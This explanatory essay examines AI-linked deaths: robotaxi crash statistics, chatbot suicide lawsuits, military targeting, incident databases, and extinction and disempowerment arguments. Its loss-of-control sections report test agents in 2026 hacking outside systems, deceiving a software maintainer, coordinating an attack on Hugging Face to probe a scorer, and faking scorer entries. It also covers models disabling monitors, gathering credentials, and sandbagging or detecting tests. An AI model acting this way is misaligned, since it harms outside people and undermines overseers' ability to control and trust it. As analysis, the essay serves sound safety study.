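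Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, but most people survive such crashes. Based on RAND's average, even a fleet that never killed anyone would have saved only about three lives by June 2026. Roughly 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so the number saved could become very large, but that projection assumes that robotaxis become common and that the reduction in serious injuries also holds for deaths.

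### Chatbots and wrongful-death suits

A chatbot cannot physically harm anyone, so any death it contributes to also involves a decision by the person who died or by someone else. This makes the cause much harder to establish than in a car crash. Most of what is publicly known comes from lawsuits, and a complaint states only what one side intends to prove.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been struggling with his mental health and had talked at length to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users converse with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his own life and that the companies had negligently offered a dangerous product to children (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).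 Google was a defendant partly because it had once employed Character.AI's founders and later rehired them (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

The defendants argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. Judge Anne Conway nevertheless let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. At this early stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether a claim can proceed.

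In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case before trial, along with others in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlements still needed final terms and court approval, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen it. The settlement left open whether the chatbot had caused or contributed to Setzer's death. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost of a trial and a grieving parent's testimony.

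Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to end his life, and they have produced logs of the conversations. OpenAI denies causing his death. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company says that, to the extent the harm can be attributed to any cause, it was at least partly due to Adam's "misuse" or unintended use of ChatGPT.

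*Raine v. OpenAI* is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. The court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that when Mathias wrote about suicide, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

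Not all of the thirty-three lawsuits concern deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the request to coordinate them were wrongful-death claims, for people aged 16 to 48. Much of the argument so far is about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A ruling on that point would settle which legal standard applies, but not whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

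Other suits allege different kinds of harm. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, which would be a malfunction if true, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and lawyers allege that ChatGPT had intensified his mental health crisis. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt one lawsuit over a killing of this kind while related state cases continued, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

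In the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself, according to the authorities. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for gun violence eight months earlier. OpenAI closed the account but did not alert the police, and she opened another. In lawsuits, the families allege that managers overruled safety staff who wanted to report her. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part and says the executive they blame was not involved in the decision. The dispute is about whether the company helped her and whether it should have warned the police.

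Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about how safe its products were. A court could rule on that charge without deciding what caused any particular death.

Even a complete list of chatbot users who died by suicide would not show that chatbots raise the suicide rate. OpenAI had about 800 million users in October 2025, and it estimated that about 1.2 million of them discussed suicide with ChatGPT each week. Worldwide, around nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. Some of them will have discussed suicide with it beforehand, simply because so many people do. Lawsuits also don't reveal the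 suicides that a chatbot helped to prevent. To measure the overall effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use chatbots, and they might find that it is harmful, negligible or even protective.

Despite this arithmetic, a company may be responsible for an individual death. Conversation logs can show what its program wrote to a vulnerable person, and a jury may conclude that those messages contributed to the death.

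### Military targeting

An army that uses AI to choose whom to bomb intends to kill, so the software is a tool people are using. How much of the decision people still make remains disputed.

American officials have confirmed that they use such software. In February 2024 a technology official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said image-recognition programs had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said people checked the programs' suggestions. Iraq's government reported 16 deaths on its side of the border, but the public record does not show which targets the software had found, or whether the pilots would have hit the same places without it.

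The best-known allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli army had itself described a system called the Gospel, which helps analysts produce targets quickly. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on another system, Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten.

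The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts examined each target individually. In both accounts, the software existed and people approved the strikes, but the accounts differ on whether those people judged the targets themselves or merely confirmed the software's output.

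If the officers are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Nobody outside the army knows how many of those people it attacked or killed. People also set the policy on how many civilian deaths to accept, which the officers described as very permissive. AI may have increased the number of deaths by producing targets faster than analysts could, even if it was not responsible for the decision to bomb homes.

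Weapons that select a target after launch would leave fewer decisions to people. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that armed drones able to attack without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel did not say that the drones were operating autonomously at the time or that they had killed anyone, though some newspapers called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon. There is no reliable worldwide count of deaths in which AI helped to choose the target, because armies seldom publish how they chose their targets.

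### What incident databases count

Several organisations collect cases like these. The best known collection, the AI Incident Database, has been public since 2020 and holds more than a thousand incidents, drawn largely from news reports. It includes both alleged and proven cases in which an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment.

An AI system can be involved in an accident without having caused it. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a crash in Phoenix in November 2026 that put three people in hospital. Surveillance video showed both Waymos standing still when a speeding car hit one of them. The case is worth recording because someone may later find a fault that was not obvious at first, but including it in a total of "AI accidents" would attribute to AI a crash that a speeding human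 driver appears to have caused.

Calculating a death rate requires a count of deaths and a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or hours of conversation. Incident databases count deaths incompletely and usually don't measure exposure. If ten times as many people use chatbots next year and the danger to each stays the same, the number of recorded incidents should rise about tenfold. That number may also rise or fall as journalists become more or less interested in the subject.

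Reporting rules distort the numbers too. Robotaxi companies must report even trivial contact to the federal regulator. In 41 per cent of the collisions with other vehicles or objects that Waymo reported, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers, by contrast, fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police, so comparing the raw totals would make robotaxis look much worse than they are. In other fields, the totals probably understate the harm. If software misses an infection and the patient dies, the hospital may record an ordinary death from infection, and nobody will report the case to a database.

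Databases of harm also leave out deaths that AI prevented. In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported on a sepsis warning system at five hospitals that was more successful than the Epic tool, which missed two thirds of cases. The system flagged some patients before they had received antibiotics. Among these, patients whose doctors confirmed the alert within three hours were about 18 per cent less likely to die in hospital than the others, after adjustment for how ill they were. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so better-staffed wards may explain part of the difference. Still, the study measured deaths, which few studies of AI in hospitals have done.

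### From single deaths to catastrophes

The Tempe crash shows that AI can contribute to a death, because investigators reconstructed what the software did second by second. The chatbot lawsuits make it plausible that AI has also contributed to deaths in other settings, but they have not yet established it. In these cases the harm came through familiar human weaknesses, such as an operator's boredom or a company's haste, and better design and supervision could have helped.

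These numbers don't measure the chance of a catastrophe, which would come about in a different way. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the chance is low, because there are very few years to count. The calculation for miles also works for years. If people had used capable AI for ten years without a catastrophe, and the danger had been the same every year, they could rule out with 95 per cent confidence only a yearly chance above about 26 per cent. Even if the yearly chance were one in five, ten years would pass without a catastrophe about one time in ten. The danger is also unlikely to stay the same, because developers keep replacing the systems with more capable ones.

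## Loss of control in tests and in use

In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for severe cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". They treat cases where an AI system merely does something its user did not intend separately, as problems of reliability.

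They judged that the systems of the time could not bring about a loss of control. Agents consistently failed on long tasks because they lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Agents also could not keep themselves running against people's wishes, because a model that copied itself would need computers to run on, and models could not dependably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require. Models had made more progress in evading oversight, but only in the laboratory. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. Models that behaved like this usually failed in basic ways, or researchers caught them. A real loss of control would require all of these abilities together, over long periods and outside the laboratory.

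That judgement came before the incidents of summer 2026. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, published a new assessment, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI agents will stay controllable. Its opinion is not wholly independent of the February report, since Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the panel.

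The panel also uses a broader definition, that people have lost control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A failure that ends after a week can meet that definition, but it meets Bengio and colleagues' only if ending it was extremely costly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a still broader definition, which requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. People who agree on all the facts may therefore disagree about whether AI has already escaped control because they define the term differently.

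### From a brief breach to permanent loss

A scale avoids some of this trouble. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such incidents from public information, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It describes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 created by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Three of these levels are enough to sort the cases of 2026.

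The mildest form of loss of control is a brief breach. An agent does something nobody authorised, such as sending an email from an account it was not supposed to use, and people stop it within hours and repair the damage cheaply.

In a running incident, agents act outside their permissions for days, either because nobody has noticed or because those who have cannot stop them immediately. People eventually regain control, but with some losses.

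The worst level is permanent loss, in which nobody can ever regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency plan on the difference between cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible". If a government could still stop a system by shutting down every large data centre in the country, the shutdown would do terrible damage, but the government could decide whether to go ahead, a choice it would not have if regaining control were impossible. Bengio and colleagues' definition covers permanent loss and the "extremely costly" cases in the level below it.

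The scale measures control, not harm. An incident's length doesn't show how much harm it did, and even a brief breach could kill somebody. It also helps to time separately how long people take to notice an incident and how long the agents then take to stop. The first mostly reflects how well people were watching, and the second is a better indication of how hard the agents are to control.

### The British tests

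In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. Each agent had a security puzzle to solve, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure everything the models could do.

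In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had 44 runs between them and took no unauthorised actions.

These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

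That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, which could have spread it to the project's users. It used several invented online identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people. None of this was part of the puzzle, and nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or to avoid doing so.

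The maintainer refused the code. The activity had begun on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, although some of the actions had limited real-world effects. It admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The agents never tried to break out of the test environment, since AISI had given them internet access.

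This case lies between a brief breach and a running incident on the scale. It lasted three days only because nobody was watching the runs live, and once staff looked, they needed an hour to end it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had a much larger incident earlier the same month. It was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be exploited, which ExploitGym's makers had not realised. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

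The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

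Within about four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks (Greenblatt 2026). But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Both agree that the scorer OpenAI was using made no such check, so the attack could not have earned the agents any extra points.

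The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging system. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full administrator access to a group of research computers. OpenAI staff began stopping the runs after a security alert on 19 July, and linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

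Eleven days passed between the first message on that board and the alert, and OpenAI later traced similar messages back to 12 May. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the attack by shutting the agents out. Afterwards OpenAI locked away the main model involved and paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account in late August.

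The outside investigators acknowledge several limits to their work. They spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed to the seven questions they would answer and could remove non-public information from their text. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records of what individual agents had done, far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They also say that some of their wording was influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI's own account matches theirs on the main events.

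The July attack weakens both reasons that Bengio and colleagues gave for their judgement in February. They had written that agents could not sustain long operations and that people usually caught the ones that misbehaved. In July, hundreds of agents divided up work for days, and OpenAI, which was running them, did not stop them for more than a week. The judgement still fits the facts, because people regained control at a cost that was large for one company but far below what the definition requires. The agents also did not show that they could keep running after staff had decided to stop them.

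### Anthropic's tests and the Australian breach

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. The task was a hacking exercise, as at AISI, but here the agents reached systems belonging to outsiders. Each break-in looks like a brief breach, but the case ranks higher on the scale because up to three months passed between the earliest test and the disclosure.

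Five days later, AISI and another testing organisation reported further cases of models trying to compromise outside systems, some of them successfully, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By August, the evidence came from more than one company and more than one test.

The Australian case is harder to assess. At a conference in New York in September, experts listed security breaches in Medicare, Australia's public healthcare system, among the summer's examples of AI slipping out of control. They said independent researchers, rather than the technology companies, had discovered the breaches, according to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista (2026). The article does not explain what an agent had been doing there, how long it went on or what data it reached. If the claim is right, the case matters because a company's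 count of its own incidents would have missed it. Without more detail, it can rank no higher on the scale than a brief breach.

None of these reports records a death.

### Early loss of control or poor security

On one reading, these events are small, early cases of what theorists predicted. The UN panel points to three conditions that researchers had long named: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that in July all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

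On the other reading, people made ordinary security mistakes, and others then described the results as if the software had intentions. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from IANS, an American firm that advises companies on security, fits this view, as its title suggests.

Strong evidence supports the second reading. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it, which wiped the board, and the tests resumed because the people in charge of the repair did not know what the other team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had software that checks the reasoning its models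 write as they work for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. AISI had set up some of its puzzles so badly that the agent wrongly concluded it could not solve them within the rules.

The mistakes don't explain why the agents used the openings they left. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the puzzle properly and went outside it anyway. OpenAI found that complicated cheating, such as searching for hidden files or the code that would grade the agent, had been rewarded and had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model. The same happened with forbidden messages between agents. These findings support the early-case reading more than anything in the attack itself does, because they suggest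 that the behaviour came partly from training and that better security would not remove it.

Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Theorists had predicted this behavior, because access and resources help with almost any goal. Here it was crude and worked poorly. Agents ignored each other's requests to wait, got in each other's way, and in some cases crashed their own machines.

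In July, Fortune (2026) reported the view that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. The records that Wijk and colleagues read a month later complicate this view. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised, but most of them joined in. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as permission. A few declined altogether, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical".

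Such sentences are weak evidence of what, if anything, an agent experiences. Language models learn from human writing, so they produce the words a person might write in a similar position, including expressions of excitement and scruples. Bengio and colleagues sensibly define abilities such as deception by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious. The July attack can also be described without saying that the programs thought or wanted anything. Hundreds of programs, given a task on one machine, sent commands to another company's servers, and they did not reliably stop after producing text that said this was forbidden.

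Claims of deception need the same care. At least 96 of the records that Wijk and colleagues studied contained false entries, all of them small trials, that the agents had added to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. AISI's case is worse because its agent set out to mislead a particular person for days.

The two readings are compatible, and OpenAI accepts both, having concluded that the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security (CyberScoop, 2026). If poor configuration was the main cause, better isolation and monitoring should make such incidents rare, as fuses and earthing did for household wiring accidents. If training is producing agents that pursue a score by whatever means work, the same precautions will help for now, but more capable agents will be harder to contain. The UN panel's brief, as quoted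 in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, classes the July attack not as random error but as misalignment, which can get worse as agents become more capable.

Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would fix the cause. So far, the public answers to both questions come from OpenAI, which has a stake in the answers.

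### Tests and ordinary use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of hacking ability, and there are good reasons to think these tests exaggerate the danger. Testers ask a model to break into systems, often with its usual safeguards off, and some of the tasks have no honest solution. During the attack, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents behind most of the activity were also allowed a very large amount of reasoning, so they kept trying after agents with less would have stopped. When OpenAI later repeated the exercise with the instructions and software that surround its public product, its models' tendency to attack the infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

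An agent may also mistake the real world for part of a test. AISI can't yet tell when its agent was treating the people it contacted as real and when it was treating them as characters in a puzzle. A model that behaves badly in a situation it treats as a game might behave better in real use. This is only partly reassuring, because the maintainer was a real person even if the agent treated him as a character.

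Other features of tests make their results too reassuring. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test questions as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. In early December 2026, the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried a report that, according to OpenAI, newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. A model may pass a test of its honesty only because it recognises the test. A model may also do real damage if it mistakes a live system for a test, as perhaps happened at AISI.

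Tests are also small, so they can miss rare events. Suppose that agents go out of bounds in one test run in five, and that ordinary safeguards make this a hundred times rarer, or one run in 500. A new set of 122 runs with the safeguards on would then have a 78 per cent chance of showing no such event, because 0.998 to the power of 122 is about 0.78. At the same rate, a company whose customers gave its agents a million tasks of that kind a day would have about 2,000 such events daily. Most customers ask for nothing like a break-in, so the true figure could be far lower, but a hundred runs are too few to measure it. In ordinary use, there may also be no security team looking at the logs an hour later.

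## The argument that advanced AI would kill or displace humanity

In the incidents of summer 2026, people could still stop the agents involved. Nobody can run the same tests on systems far more capable than those, because nobody has built any. The case that such systems would kill or displace humanity is therefore an argument from premises:

1. People will build AI systems that are extremely powerful, meaning that they outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, business strategy, hacking and persuasion.
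2. The goals of these systems will not reliably be the ones their developers intended.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that has more resources and keeps running, so these systems will tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Humans will then come to harm, either as a side effect of what the systems do or because they are an obstacle to it.

The conclusion follows only if all four are true. Some of the agents in the July attack arguably fit the second and third, since they pursued a score in ways OpenAI had not wanted and collected credentials that might be useful later. They fell far short of the first, and nobody died.

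### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

The third premise goes back to Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that even a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous. It cannot win games while it is off, so staying on helps it win. More computing power would let it examine more positions, so taking over other people's computers helps too. Nobody has to program in a goal of surviving or acquiring resources, because a system that plans well enough can work out that both are useful.

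Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it instrumental convergence because systems with very different final goals converge on the same intermediate, or instrumental, goals. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne credit both men with the idea and name accumulating power as one such goal.

Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with a program that plays suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing, but doesn't lead it to realise that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty instead.

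The third premise applies more strongly to some goals than to others. A program that has to translate one letter by five o'clock gains almost nothing from taking over a data centre, while one that has to raise a company's profits for twenty years might gain a lot. Carlsmith lists the time span of a system's objectives as one factor in its safety. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to want AI workers that pursue the company's long-term success, often at the expense of rivals.

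Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the strongest current version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Much of their case concerns the second premise. They expect the goals that emerge from training to differ from the intended ones, because developers do not design a model's goals directly. They compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, but people then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Such a mismatch may be harmless in a weak system, but they argue that it would be fatal in a superintelligence and that nobody would get a second try.

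The comparison is suggestive, but evolution had no foresight and could not inspect a brain and correct it, as developers can to some extent with a model. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees. People often argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that AI could come to control the fate of humans in the same way. But chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI. Chimpanzees are also more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

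### Harm without malice or consciousness

None of the four premises involves hatred. In a 2026 CNN report carried by Scripps News, Soares described escaped AI systems with a goal they can achieve better by running more computers. He said that if they do not care about people and have no reason to keep the planet habitable, they will by default change it into something people cannot survive. Similarly, engineers who flood a valley for a reservoir drown the beetles there without needing to hate them.

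Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers reject the extinction argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They point to the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants is thought to have changed the atmosphere and helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. This counts against the idea that intelligence decides who survives, but it also shows that one form of life can destroy others without any intention, merely by changing their surroundings.

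An AI system might harm people if doing so would help it reach its goal, for example because they are trying to switch it off or competing with it for electricity. Carlsmith says that this requires no hatred. He describes building agents much more intelligent than humans as "playing with fire", although such agents, unlike fire, could work against the people trying to contain them.

The argument also doesn't require an AI system to feel anything. A goal here is just an outcome that a system's actions steer towards, as a chess program's moves steer towards checkmate. Carlsmith's version requires systems that plan using a model of the world, and that model must be reasonably accurate about what they could do with more power. A program might meet both conditions without having any experiences.

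*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. A considerable proportion of them linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or a similar mental state, and these papers tended to assume that machines would acquire such states rather than show how. This is a good reason to doubt those papers, but it does not affect a version of the argument that leaves consciousness out.

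### Handing over control gradually

In a slower version of the argument, people gradually come to depend on AI, and no system has to seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people to function. People in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because customers earn money from their own work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that money would by default go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

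Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to states funded by oil, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they need them less. AI could also do much of the work of the police and the army, so a government would no longer have to worry about whether its forces would obey.

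People might notice all this and still not stop it, because anyone who refuses to hand over a task to AI loses out to someone who agrees. A company that has a person approve every decision may be slower than its competitors, and a country that does the same may fall behind its rivals. Governments could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes.

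Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same route from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive, and concludes that much of the prevention would have to come from managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs.

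Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher then at the University of Edinburgh, describes a related danger in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She distinguishes decisive risks, in which a single overwhelming event destroys humanity or its prospects, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. She compares the accumulative kind to the situation of a frog in slowly heating water, according to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*. In her account, society becomes less resilient over the years until a shock it could once have survived brings it down. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario does not depend on such a shock. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think accumulative risks are less likely than decisive ones, though she admits her hypothesis needs more support.

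The weakest step in the gradual argument is from people losing their jobs to humanity permanently losing control. If AI systems obey their owners, the owners are still in control, which would be an oligarchy rather than a world without human power. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the work would be too fast and complex for owners to oversee, and that any who tried would lose out to competitors. That may be true of a single company, but governments have often limited competition, for example by banning child labour, and people would still have votes while AI was taking over. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment, not that it is inevitable.

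*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that both accounts also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while people were still doing some essential work, they could threaten to stop doing it.

### Two calculations

Carlsmith broke the argument about power-seeking AI into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

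| What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, if the earlier steps are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI systems that are powerful, make plans and understand what power would bring | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
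| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do serious damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable, but says he gives them because a phrase such as "significant risk" would make it harder for others to disagree with him usefully.

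Cappelen and colleagues start from the other end and ask how humanity could escape. They consider four ways:

- a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- a cultural plateau, in which people ban the research
- alignment, in which powerful systems have no goal that would lead them to destroy humanity
- oversight, in which people reliably detect dangerous systems and disable them

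Humanity is destroyed only if all four escapes fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 0.9 to the power of 4, or about 66 per cent. At 10 per cent each, a strong optimist's estimate, it is one in ten thousand. The 90 and 10 per cent estimates differ by a factor of nine for each escape, but the resulting probabilities differ by a factor of 6,561.

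Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimist's numbers unreasonable and put the risk at 5 per cent or more. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that one of the two plateaus will prevent extremely powerful AI leaves a 20 per cent chance that neither will. To keep the overall risk below 5 per cent, that person must also be more than 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would work in that case, because 20 per cent of 25 per cent is 5 per cent.

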